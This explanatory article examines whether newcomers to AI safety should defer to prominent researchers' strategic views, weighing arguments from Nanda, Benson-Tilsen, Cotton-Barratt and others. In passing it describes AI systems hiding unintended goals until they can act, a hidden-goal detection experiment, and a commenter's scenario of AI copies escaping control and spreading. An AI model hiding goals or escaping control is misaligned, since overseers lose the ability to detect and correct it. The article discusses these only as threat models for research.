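# Deference to prominent researchers' strategic views in AI safety

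## What strategic views, research taste and deference are

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. The people in it spend most of their days on narrow problems, but they also hold opinions on much larger questions: how soon AI will match people at most intellectual work, what could go wrong when it does, and which research would help. Newcomers often take these larger opinions from well-known researchers, including some who have asked them not to. Most of the argument over whether newcomers should do this has taken place on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

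Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda (2025) writes that when he gives talks about this research, people ask whether it will really help with alignment, and whether any of it matters if some AI companies don't take alignment seriously. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He is happy to try to answer, but he thinks people take his answers "way too seriously". They assume that someone who is good at the research must also be good at these questions, but in his view a research record is much weaker evidence of that than they suppose.

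### One experiment and the claims around it

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) recommend tasks that show researchers whether their methods work. In one example, some researchers train a language model to have a hidden goal, and others try to identify it.

The people looking for the goal must choose how to search. They could question the model, read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or train a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one particular piece of information in the model's internal activity. If they find an odd pattern, they must decide whether it is worth a week of their time. They must also notice when a planned experiment would come out the same way whether or not their favourite explanation is true. Research taste is the trained judgement that guides such choices. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability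 who works at the AI company Anthropic, uses the term more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems.

The usual argument for running the experiment begins with a threat model, a concrete account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In this case, a future system has a goal that its developers never intended, and it hides the goal until it can act on it. The argument then gives a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the work would reduce the danger. In this theory, researchers who can find goals that colleagues planted learn to find goals that nobody planted, and a developer who sees such a goal prevents the catastrophe by holding the system back or retraining it.

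Any of these steps could fail. More capable systems might hide their goals in ways unlike the planted examples. A company racing its rivals might release the system anyway, or the dangerous system might arrive before the tools are ready. The worst danger might instead be people misusing AI that works as its makers intended. A strategic view is a judgement about questions such as when advanced AI will come, what could go wrong, and which kinds of work would help.

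Researchers usually meet these judgements as part of a research agenda, a set of related projects based on one idea of how they would make AI safer. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of such agendas, lists the kind of interpretability that Nanda's team now does. This agenda's theory of change is that people with interpretability skills can quickly build tools for monitoring and controlling AI if they work on concrete problems. The catalogue estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it.

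A team can do excellent experiments guided by a mistaken strategic view, and it can change that view without losing its skills. In 2025, Nanda's team changed its view of which work would help. It had pursued the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks, but was disappointed with the progress and turned to narrower problems that it could test on current models. Nanda and colleagues report that the "skills, tools and tastes" of the old work carried over well.

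Research taste and strategy overlap. Under Olah's definition, choosing a problem is a matter of taste, and he also tells researchers to ask whether their problems serve the goals they care about, which is a strategic question.

### Two reasons to defer

Deference means holding a view because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons for it. Everyone does this about most things. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) lists questions from vaccines and tariffs to the fair price of a bicycle, and notes that a person can become an expert on almost any small set of them but never on most.

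People defer for different reasons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, separates two. In *epistemic deferring*, I adopt your view because I think you are in a better position to know, as a patient does with a doctor. In *deferring to authority*, I go along with you because there is a formal or social expectation that I should. An employee puts up a fire alarm because the boss said so. Someone helping a friend with dinner cuts the carrots the friend's way while privately thinking that another way is better. Neither of them has to change their mind about anything. (Philosophers use the word "authority" differently. For Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, it covers the standing we grant people because of their knowledge or understanding, which is Cotton-Barratt's epistemic kind.)

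The two are easy to confuse. A boss often does know more about what needs doing, so an employee who adopted an assumption for the job can come to believe it. A junior person may also repeat a high-status person's opinion mainly to be accepted. Cotton-Barratt points out that this motive can pass for respect for the person's knowledge, since they may well know better.

Fellowships in AI safety, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers as mentors for some weeks or months, encourage this confusion. A fellow who joins a mentor's project agrees only to follow the mentor's lead on what to do, but may well leave believing that the mentor's agenda is the most promising one in the field.

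Deferring to authority can still be useful, because large projects need people who will carry out a plan they would not have chosen. Cotton-Barratt thinks effective altruists are too shy about asking for this openly. He worries that they instead coordinate people by pressing them to share the same beliefs, which works less well and does more harm to people's thinking.

### Before and after counting other people's opinions

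Someone who defers can still remember what they would have thought otherwise. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends keeping track of both an *independent impression* and an *all-things-considered view*. An independent impression (often called an inside view) is what a person would believe from their own study of the arguments, before giving any weight to others' disagreement. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after also weighing others' opinions.

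Timelines make a good example. These are estimates of when AI of a stated, very high capability will exist, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Suppose a newcomer studies the arguments for a month and arrives at a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. She then learns that several researchers, whose judgement she rates above her own, say 60%. She doesn't know why they say it. If she gives her own figure a quarter of the weight and theirs three quarters, she gets

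0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%.

Her independent impression is still 20%, and her all-things-considered view is 50%. One of the researchers then explains an argument she had overlooked, and she finds it convincing. Her independent impression rises to 40% and, with the same weights, her all-things-considered view rises to 55%. The rise in her independent impression is not deference, because under Aird's definition an independent impression can take account of other people's reasons, but not the bare fact that they hold the view.

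The hard part is choosing the weights, which the arithmetic doesn't determine. The formula is also open to dispute. A reader who replied to Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) favours multiplying odds, at least where people come to a question with no earlier evidence. With the newcomer's first figures, multiplying odds of 1 to 4 and 3 to 2 gives 3 to 8, or about 27%, well below 50%.

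Aird wants people to say which of the two figures they are reporting. If the newcomer tells a friend "50%", and the friend has already heard 60% from the researchers, the friend will count the researchers' opinion twice. If this happens enough, it produces an information cascade, in which each person follows those before them and stops adding what they themselves know. Some philosophers also see value in keeping the first figure. *Six Roles for Inclination* calls a person "inclined" towards her original conclusion if it still seems right to her even though she accepts that the experts are probably right, and argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

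Aird uses his all-things-considered view for decisions, including those about his research and career. A reader of his post argued for acting on one's own impression instead. If everybody does this, the spread of careers will roughly match the community's pooled judgement, whereas people who all act on one pooled view may crowd into the single most likely scenario. The reader added that people know their own view in more detail, and that someone who acts on another person's view may later find out that this person would have advised something else. Aird accepted the point about detail but resisted the one about crowding, because people differ in what they are good at and a community can deliberately spread its members across scenarios, though that answer depends on the community actually doing so.

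Keeping the figures apart is also harder than the example suggests. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* puts the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter says these numbers are close to their view before deference, and that counting other experts' views would widen the range and move the midpoint somewhat later. But the commenter admits that the two views are hard to separate fully, since their "own" view grew out of conversations with many people.

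### Why the question presses in AI safety

Deferring to experts works best where experts find out when they are wrong. Cotton-Barratt recommends it to people who are starting to learn a subject with something like agreed measures of progress. He excludes subjects without such measures and says he is more confused about the right advice there. AI strategy seems to be one of those subjects. Even for research taste, feedback is slow. Olah notes that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether an idea was good. Strategic claims can take much longer to check. A forecast about 2035 can't be checked until then, and the claim that some line of research prevented a catastrophe may never be, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research.

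The experts also disagree, and Ord thinks the evidence on timelines is too thin for anyone to be sure. Newcomers can't wait for them to agree, because a fellowship lasts weeks or months and the fellow needs a project near the start. One recent graduate, replying to Nanda's guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, asked how much time to spend choosing between research agendas before learning the basics of one.

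Many people are in this position at once. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. So most people in that subfield arrived recently and had to pick a direction while still learning what the options were.

### The people and organisations

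Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, published a survey that gives some idea of whom people follow. In October 2022, 91 users of the two forums said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. The two commonest answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report forecasting advanced AI while she worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A middle group followed:

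- Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*;
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center;
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger of AI for more than twenty years and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group;
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

Anyone could respond, so the sample probably does not represent the forums, let alone the field. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much study makes a view an independent impression rather than deference, and some may have overstated their independence because it is more flattering.

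Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, is now called Coefficient Giving. MATS is a fellowship in which Nanda and others mentor newcomers. Nanda was once the junior researcher himself. He worked with Olah at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, according to his introduction on the podcast AXRP (2023).

### Three positions

Nanda thinks a good research record should give a person's strategic views only a little extra weight. He advises people to learn many researchers' views well enough to argue for them, then form some overall picture. He calls forming one's own views valuable but "somewhat overrated". Benson-Tilsen asks more of newcomers, and has told dozens of them to stop trying so hard to defer and to become experts on the key questions. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), he argues that people who copy an opinion don't get the detailed thinking that produced it, so they can't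 act on it well or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. Clarke thinks most people lack the time to become experts, and asks those people to defer openly and name the person they are following. Benson-Tilsen wants this too, wherever people are going to defer anyway. The disagreement depends on how far skill at research carries over to strategy, whether a newcomer's own attempt at the large questions is worth the months it takes, how much of the harm goes away once people say whom they are following, and whether anyone can identify good strategists before events show who was right.

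## The case that good research is weak evidence of good strategy

Nanda thinks skill at research doesn't carry over very far to strategy, mainly because people get a lot of feedback on empirical research and very little on strategic reasoning. Someone can therefore be excellent at research and keep bad views on strategy.

Suppose an interpretability researcher trains a probe to detect when a language model is lying. By evening she can test it on a few hundred statements she didn't use in training. If it responds to long sentences rather than to lies, she fixes it or drops it, and she is a little more suspicious of the next probe that looks too good. Suppose she also believes that an AI company would delay a profitable product if her probe showed that the model was hiding its goals. Nothing she does that day will test this belief. She can reason from how companies have behaved with other dangerous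 products, but she can't easily tell whether the comparison holds. She may keep the belief for years without encountering anything that forces her to give it up.

Nanda suspects that some researchers thrive on quick corrections and do much worse without them, forming a bad view of the big picture and never seeing enough evidence to change their minds. He gives no data for this, but psychologists have reached similar conclusions about expertise in general. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), which compares two schools of research on professional intuition, concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience produces expertise only where it gives people "immediate, accurate feedback".

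Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so neither researchers nor full-time strategists can have trained their intuitions about how it tends to go through practice. If some people are still better at strategy, they probably reason more carefully or know more. Nanda thinks people vary a lot in this skill, and that being good at something is much rarer without good feedback.

Research and strategy differ only in degree in how much feedback they provide, though. As Olah notes, researchers also get little feedback on their choice of problems, so choosing problems well is a better sign of strategic ability than running experiments quickly.

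### What a strategist needs to know

Researchers do have some of what strategy requires. Nanda thinks a strategist needs enough technical competence to notice when they are saying something deeply confused, or at least easy access to experts who can tell them. They also need a sense of what a technique will eventually be able to do, but they don't need to know all the latest papers or write efficient code. Experienced researchers have usually spent more time thinking about the problem, which helps, though Nanda warns that people's opinions often reflect whom they talk to most.

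The rest of his list is knowledge that nobody looks for when hiring a researcher. Take the theory of change for finding hidden goals. Anyone who wants to know whether it would work in practice needs a view on several other matters:

- what future AI systems will be able to do and what their psychology will be like, including whether a real hidden goal would resemble the ones researchers plant;
- how much companies and governments will sacrifice for safety, in money or in performance (people in the field call this cost the "alignment tax");
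- which companies the economics favour to reach AGI first, and whether "first" will mean anything if several get there by stages;
- whether a government will run the project itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb;
- how likely a catastrophe is to come from losing control of AI, compared with misuse, accidents or something nobody has thought of.

Nanda says that most researchers, including him, haven't been selected for knowing these things.

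The idea is older than his post. In 2017, Carrickflynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* described "disentanglement research", which breaks huge, badly defined questions about AI into pieces that other people can study. After more than a year of recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, he had come to think that this work requires a separate aptitude, like an aptitude for languages, that doesn't necessarily go with other talents. He thought the only good sign that someone could do it was that they had done it before.

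A commenter thought Nanda was putting too much weight on aptitude. The commenter had experience of the medical establishment, and expected that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it from outside would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, it may also need people who have worked in them. Nanda thinks strategy takes both clear thinking and this kind of knowledge. A good interpretability paper is limited evidence of either. Its author may have found an easy problem that nobody had got round to, which is how Nanda describes many of his own projects, and may know nothing about governments.

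### Weak or moderate evidence

In the summary of his post, Nanda calls a research record "weak" evidence of good strategic views, but in the main text he calls it "moderate" evidence. Both words can be fair, although the difference looks like a slip.

Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they get new evidence, shows why. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10 researchers in every 100 are good strategists, and that good strategists are three times as likely as the others to have a strong research record: 60% of them have one, against 20% of the rest. Then 6 of the 10 good strategists have a strong record, and so do 18 of the 90 others. If all you know about someone is that they are one of these 24, the chance that they are a good strategist is

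(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

The research record has raised the chance that someone is a good strategist from 10% to 25%, which seems reasonable to call a moderate gain. But three out of four researchers with strong records are still not good strategists, so the record is a weak reason to adopt anyone's views.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If one researcher in three were a good strategist, the same record would raise the chance from 33% to 60%. Two people could agree about how strongly a research record indicates strategic skill and still disagree about whether to trust the researcher, because one thinks good strategists are more common. Nobody has measured how common they are or how strongly a research record indicates the skill. Nanda thinks the skill is rare, and his warning depends on that assumption as well as on the claim that research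 and strategy take different abilities.

He makes an exception for ground-breaking research, such as Olah's early work on circuits, which are groups of connections inside a neural network that together carry out a recognisable computation. He thinks this is better evidence, especially if someone has done it more than once, because a single success could be luck. In the example, a second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the chance from 25% to 50%.

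But two breakthroughs by one person are unlikely to be independent in that way. The second may mostly confirm that the person is an excellent researcher. In that case, no number of breakthroughs can raise the chance that they are a good strategist above the share of good strategists among excellent researchers, which might be only 30%. Nanda similarly cautions that such work shows someone can pursue an ambitious research goal successfully, but not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter when AGI comes.

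Nanda's other exception is for questions about what people in the field believe. He thinks it makes sense to defer to experienced researchers on these, because they have talked to many colleagues and can describe the range of their opinions.

### Objections from the discussion

Many of the readers who commented on Nanda's post agreed with him, but several thought he had drawn the line in the wrong place.

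hyperion, a LessWrong user who works on strategy in AI policy, argued that it depends on the kind of research. Mechanistic interpretability is so detailed and gives such good feedback that it makes strategic thinking harder to learn. Research on AI's effects on society gets slower feedback, and hyperion thinks that many social sciences train strategic skill well, naming the political scientist Francis Fukuyama among the examples. The reply in the thread was that interpretability does train some of the abilities hyperion had in mind, such as thinking in scenarios, and that it is hard to know who is skilled in a field where nobody finds out who was right.

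That reply seems stronger to me, and Fukuyama himself illustrates it. hyperion went on to mention Fukuyama's "infamous" prediction of the end of history as a claim that people can judge only in hindsight. Slow feedback doesn't teach anyone by itself. A social scientist may well know more than an interpretability researcher about how states behave, one of the items on Nanda's list, but years of work on questions that never get settled could also just make a person more confident.

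Another commenter pointed out that prominence itself can improve someone's strategic views. Well-known researchers get confidential information and time with important people, whether or not they started out with good judgement. This is a reason to raise the 25% figure somewhat. The commenter admitted that people also try harder to persuade prominent researchers, but thought the overall effect was probably good. The size of the benefit is hard to judge, given Nanda's remark that people's opinions reflect the company they keep.

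One reader objected that none of this helps a layperson much. Even other researchers probably can't tell who is a good strategist, so a researcher's word may be the best that most people can get. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* supports this by arguing that the usual tests for choosing between experts don't give novices the justification they want. For example, a novice may trust one expert because the other has a financial interest, without being able to judge whether the trusted expert is any less compromised.

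The answer in the thread was that if every adviser is less reliable than you thought, you may go on listening to the same ones, but you should be much less certain of what you believe. I think this is right. In the example, a person choosing between a researcher with a strong record and one picked at random should choose the first, since 25% is better than 10%, but they shouldn't be as confident in the resulting view as they would be if the figure were 90%. A newcomer on a fellowship is also in a somewhat better position than a layperson, because they can ask several researchers and compare their reasons.

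One commenter went further than Nanda, arguing that even skilled strategists are useless on a panel unless they have thought deeply about the particular question or one close to it, and that their knowledge can quickly go out of date. The reply was that someone who has thought a lot about AI in general can probably say something useful about a new question, though less reliably. The commenter accepted that some skill carries over, but maintained that technical alignment strategy, corporate and government strategy, and AI welfare are different enough that an expert on one will be well behind the experts on the others. If so, a person's success as a strategist on one of these subjects is limited evidence of how good their views on the others are.

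### Whether strategy is a different field

Philosophers call what Nanda is worried about "epistemic trespassing". *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they aren't. Its best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the treatment and concluded that it didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud.

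For Ballantyne, a field is a set of questions and can be much narrower than a university subject. Experts in a field have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Some questions are "hybridized": answering them takes evidence or skills from more than one field. An expert who answers a hybridized question from one field alone may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. Once they realise this, they have a reason to be less confident, unless they can show that the gap does no harm.

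By this standard, AI safety strategy overlaps with technical research but extends beyond it. Interpretability researchers are the right people to ask whether a probe can find a planted goal. Whether such probes will prevent a catastrophe is a hybridized question, because the answer depends both on what the probes can do, which these researchers know more about than almost anyone, and on what companies and governments do with the results.

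Ballantyne considers three defenses a trespasser might give for a confident answer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is why astronomers can ignore astrologers. An interpretability researcher can't say this about economics or political science. The second is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question. This is hard to believe about AI strategy while so many well-informed people disagree.

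The third defence, that the trespasser's skills carry over, is the one people are most likely to use for a brilliant researcher. Ballantyne tests it against experiments on how people transfer what they have learned. In one, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target. When the target moved to a new depth, a small change to the task, the boys who had been taught how light bends at the surface needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. In another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure.

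The closest parallel to AI strategy probably comes from a study in which historians and high school students tried to explain the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, other historians came next, and the students did worst. Skill at weighing documents helped the other historians, but it didn't make up for their lack of specialist knowledge. Similarly, a good AI researcher may be better at strategy than a random member of the public but worse than someone who also knows the politics and economics.

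People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. Someone who spends all day on technical problems might likewise think a better measurement would overcome a company's refusal to act on a safety result.

These experiments involved puzzles, schoolchildren and historians, so they don't show how well AI researchers do at strategy. They do support Ballantyne's modest conclusion that nobody should assume a skill has carried over to a new field until there is a record of good judgement there. He says that if a classical pianist who hasn't studied jazz claims to play bebop, we should ask to hear some. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, add that skills are less likely to transfer the further people move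 from their own field.

Experts sometimes carry their privileged status into domains outside their specialty (Watson 2022), and listeners can easily miss when this happens. Ballantyne and Dunning report a survey in which people who understood how scientific method limits what scientists can claim trusted scientists more. Those limits are a sensible reason to trust a researcher's experimental results, but a much worse reason to trust the same researcher's opinion about what governments will do, because no experiment limits what they can say about that. A disclaimer may not fix this. According to *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), expert witnesses in court can still trespass after saying that they aren't speaking as experts.

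Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* takes Ballantyne to be telling people to stay within their own fields, and objects that somebody has to decide which field a question belongs to. This is a little unfair to Ballantyne, who objects only to confident answers from people outside a field, not to their investigating its questions. But the objection matters for AI strategy, because some of its questions don't belong to any field. Economists know things about competition between companies that AI researchers don't, but no established profession understands the psychology of AI systems that don't exist yet. A researcher who talks about that isn't trespassing and may know as much as anyone does, but the lack of feedback still gives us reason to doubt them.

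Researchers can talk about strategy in some respectable ways. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassers (experts who judge questions outside their field) have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised. But they say trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. Ballantyne suggests working with someone from the other field who can test an answer. He also lets experts make conditional claims. For example, an interpretability researcher can say that *if* companies act on what a probe finds, a certain kind of hidden goal will be less dangerous. A newcomer can reasonably defer to the researcher on that claim, but should ask someone else whether the companies will act.

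## The case that newcomers should work out the strategic questions themselves

In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen lists eleven ways that relying on other people's opinions causes problems. The first is that a newcomer who asks a different expert about each step of an argument can still end up with a few conclusions and little idea how anyone reached them. He doesn't object to deference itself, and he likes the idea of treating an expert's opinion as a challenge to investigate, but he objects when people accept the opinion and look no further.

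### What a copied opinion leaves out

Suppose a fellow joins a project on finding goals that have been deliberately planted in AI models. Her mentor thinks there is a 40% chance that this line of work will help prevent a catastrophe, and she adopts his figure. Halfway through the fellowship, another group publishes evidence that the methods for finding planted goals miss most of the goals that models pick up by themselves during training. She now has to decide whether to change her estimate, and by how much.

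That depends on how the mentor got to 40%. Perhaps he sees an 80% chance that planted goals resemble natural ones, and a 50% chance that companies will act on what the tools find (these are made-up figures):

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

If the new result lowers the first figure to 20%, his estimate falls to 10%, and the fellow should probably look for another project. But his estimate may not depend on whether the goals look alike. He may see an 80% chance that the practice makes researchers quick at building tools for whatever turns up, and the same 50% chance that companies act. That also comes to 40%, and the bad result hardly changes it. She can't tell which reasoning he used, because she took only the number from him.

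During the fellowship, a newcomer can ask the researcher about his estimate in person. Afterwards, she may keep relying on it for years without anyone telling her it is out of date.

A copied opinion is also a poor guide to what to do. A commenter on Nanda's advice to newcomers imagines Bob, who asks an expert called Alice what he should work on. Alice has a detailed picture of the risks and several possible solutions, but she summarizes it as "robustness of neural networks". Bob then makes networks robust in some way that Alice never meant. The commenter gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on Alice's topic, against 50% on a topic he has thought through himself, so hers would have to be fifty times as valuable to be the better choice. But if Alice is around to supervise, the commenter thinks Bob would probably do more good by carrying out her agenda. Most fellows are in that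 position during their fellowship.

In a comment under his own post, *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, gives a technical example of how the missing detail helps. (LARP is live-action role-play.) Training a neural network is a bit like walking downhill in fog, and sometimes the walker stops making progress. One engineer thinks the walker is stuck in a hollow that isn't the lowest point around. He can basically test this only by starting again from somewhere else. Another thinks the walker is zigzagging along a long, narrow valley with an almost level floor. She can measure the shape of the valley, try a training method that copes well with valleys, or look for zigzags in the steps. If she is right, the results should all agree, and if they don't, she has to rethink several other beliefs. Wentworth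 says this advantage doesn't depend on whether her explanation is true, since she will learn more from being wrong than the first engineer will.

Researchers can rarely test a strategic question three times in an afternoon. But a fellow who knows that her mentor's 40% estimate assumes that goals deliberately trained into a model resemble those that arise naturally at least knows to watch for papers that test this assumption.

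Benson-Tilsen's next two dangers are about motivation. Acting on an opinion is discouraging when you can't see for yourself why the action is good. People who are going to defer anyway also look for less new information, because it matters less to them. If the fellow plans to believe whatever her mentor says on Monday, she has little reason to read the bad result carefully over the weekend.

Three more dangers come from inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour. The mentor may work on planted goals because the experiments are cheap and suit students, while the fellow concludes that the mentor considers this the most important problem in the field. Benson-Tilsen, asked by a reader to explain this danger, said that actions tend to express a cruder version of a belief than the one in the person's head. Someone who copies the belief gets the cruder version, and then avoids fixing its contradictions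 because that would mean disagreeing with the expert. People can also copy a pose, acting as if they believed something only to keep up the act. And if an organisation says things for public relations, its own admirers may end up believing them.

The rest of the list concerns groups. When many people defer, they amplify information cascades, make the same mistakes and leave promising ideas unexplored. Funding based on other people's opinions attracts hype, fraud and people who want power. These problems get worse when people defer to whoever already has followers. Deference also reinforces itself to the extent that deferring makes people more deferential in general.

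Benson-Tilsen describes mechanisms but gives no cases, so the list can't show how common these dangers are. The first danger needs the least evidence because it follows almost directly from what deference is. The dangers about poses and public relations need more because they depend on how people in the field behave.

Benson-Tilsen's advice is milder than his list of dangers might suggest. He wants people to remember the dangers when they defer, and to notice whether they are believing what someone told them, a belief they inferred from the person's actions, or a performance. He also wants them to give substantial weight in decisions to expectations based on what they can see for themselves. A commenter suggested deferring about what is worth investigating. When someone you trust is confident of something surprising, you plan to look into what they looked into, then judge it for yourself.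 Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a better place to defer.

### Conversations with 75 fellows

One LessWrong writer has talked one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows from five programmes (ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal), sometimes casually and sometimes about their careers or research. The writer thinks a large fraction of fellows can't explain even one threat model step by step, can't predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question, and haven't written down their own account of the danger to find its flaws.

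This is one person's impression. The writer didn't test anybody or count the failures, and "a large fraction" could mean a third or most of them. Most of the 75 worked on governance, and the writer is less sure about technical researchers. The writer also admits to fitting the description and says this may be why they see it in others. The sample could mislead in either direction, because fellows who seek out career chats may be less settled than the rest, but the most confused people may also be the least willing to say so at an elite fellowship on AI risk. There is also no comparison group, and it would be useful to know how many of the mentors could pass.

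The writer thinks that the basic questions in AI safety are still open, and that a researcher who can't say why alignment is hard can't tell whether a project helps. A chemist, by contrast, can do good work without a theory of why chemistry matters, because the field is mature and the next useful experiment is often fairly clear.

Wentworth makes a more general version of this argument with a story about his grandfather, an estate agent. When his grandfather's business was slow late in life, Wentworth asked him why clients came to him. He had never thought about it, but he had met most of them through town politics and events, which he had largely given up. He had done well for decades without knowing why, because the market rewarded what worked. Wentworth thinks people without any model of what they are doing can make plenty of progress where feedback is good and easy discoveries remain,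 but much less where either is missing.

By this argument, people working on AI strategy need to understand what they are doing because they get so little feedback. But newcomers get no more feedback on their models of how companies will behave than senior researchers do, so the lack of feedback gives them no extra reason to trust their own judgment.

### Exercises

The writer who talked to the fellows recommends starting by writing out why you think AI could cause a catastrophe, without looking anything up, and noticing where you get stuck. Those are probably the places where you have been relying on someone else.

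One reader replied that this was easy and gave a threat model on the spot. In it, someone builds an AI that is smarter than any person, pursues goals, learns from experience and is cheap to copy. Human work then wastes resources, nobody understands what is going on, and whoever or whatever is in charge doesn't need people, who at best live on as well-kept pets.

The argument is clear, but other readers soon found its weak spot. An aligned AI wouldn't copy itself if people asked it not to. The first reader, however, didn't expect alignment to last. If there are many copies and they keep learning, alignment could fail somewhere, and a copy that escaped control could spread like a cancer.

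A newcomer who had written the same argument alone could get this far in an hour by attacking her own draft. She would find that it depends on alignment failing even after someone has achieved it, which she hadn't mentioned. She could then ask whether she has a reason to believe that or just heard it on a podcast. The answer also affects her project, because a probe that checks a model once before release won't do much about goals that change a year later.

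Another of the writer's exercises is learning to predict what a senior researcher would say about a new question, and why. You pick someone who has published a lot, such as Christiano or Yudkowsky, read their work closely for perhaps five hours a week, and list everything you don't understand. This won't give you a view of your own, but it would have helped the fellow with the 40%, who needed to know how her mentor would take the bad result.

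Nanda gave similar advice in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022). He recommends spending an hour with a blank document, and he likes to repeat people's arguments back to them in his own words and ask what he got wrong. Experts find it easier to correct a summary than to explain from scratch, and paraphrasing shows him where he is confused. By default, he asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces the risk. He also tries to find out whether they chose the work because they think it matters most or because they enjoy it and are good at it, since a newcomer should draw quite different conclusions in each case.

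Holden Karnofsky describes the most demanding exercise in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021). You stop trusting other people's judgement on a question and dig into it as deeply as you can, ideally until you can keep up with the experts on that narrow point. He says this activity has done more than any other to shape the way he thinks.

Karnofsky's main example comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, where he helped investigate whether insecticide-treated mosquito nets prevent malaria cheaply. The usual case for the nets is good, since randomised trials found that they save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect. But when he read the trials, he found that some of the researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which charities don't do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities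 now hand out. So he and his colleagues had to find out how many people use their nets today and whether mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide. Some people told them that malaria falls wherever charities distribute nets, but in at least one case the figures behind this claim came from a model built on the assumption that nets work.

The usual case for bed nets held up fairly well. Karnofsky guessed that people use their nets properly 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, though he still worried about insecticide resistance. He says most of GiveWell's investigations were more complicated and left more doubt.

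He can't do this often, and he estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust of some kind. He does it partly to learn whom to trust. He picks a small part of a subject, studies it until he understands it thoroughly, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then trusts them on the rest. The fellow could do this with the question of whether planted goals resemble natural ones, by reading the experiments and seeing which senior people discuss them carefully and respond to criticism.

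That would be a good use of a few weeks, with two cautions. Karnofsky could trace the claim about bed nets back to trials, but much of AI strategy has no trials to check. And if skill at technical questions is only weak evidence of skill at political ones, reasoning well about planted goals gives others little reason to trust someone's views on governments.

### Objections

Nanda doubts that newcomers will get closer to the truth by thinking for themselves. He doesn't think it's hard to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and to adopt their views, especially if he averages the views of several people. He happily does this with biosecurity.

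This is hard to dispute as a claim about accuracy, but Benson-Tilsen's first objection still applies. An average of five researchers' estimates may well be the best number available, but the fellow can't use it to work out what the bad result means for her project. Someone also has to choose the five researchers. Nanda notes that the vast majority of the world thought AI safety was nonsense when he wrote, so a newcomer who deferred to general opinion would have stayed out of the field. Newcomers who defer to AI safety researchers instead have already made a large judgement themselves.

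Nanda's main reason for forming his own views is motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. The quality of his research comes second, and both matter more to him here than accuracy. He imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. His all-things-considered view should give each of them 10%, but he would get much more done by picking one at random and adopting that person's outlook completely. If a tenth of his time on an agenda produces much less than a tenth of what full-time work would, picking one is the better choice, even though that person will probably be wrong. This is an odd kind of independence, because he would be borrowing a whole way of thinking for the sake of the work, and he would need to remember that he had given it only a 10% chance of being right.

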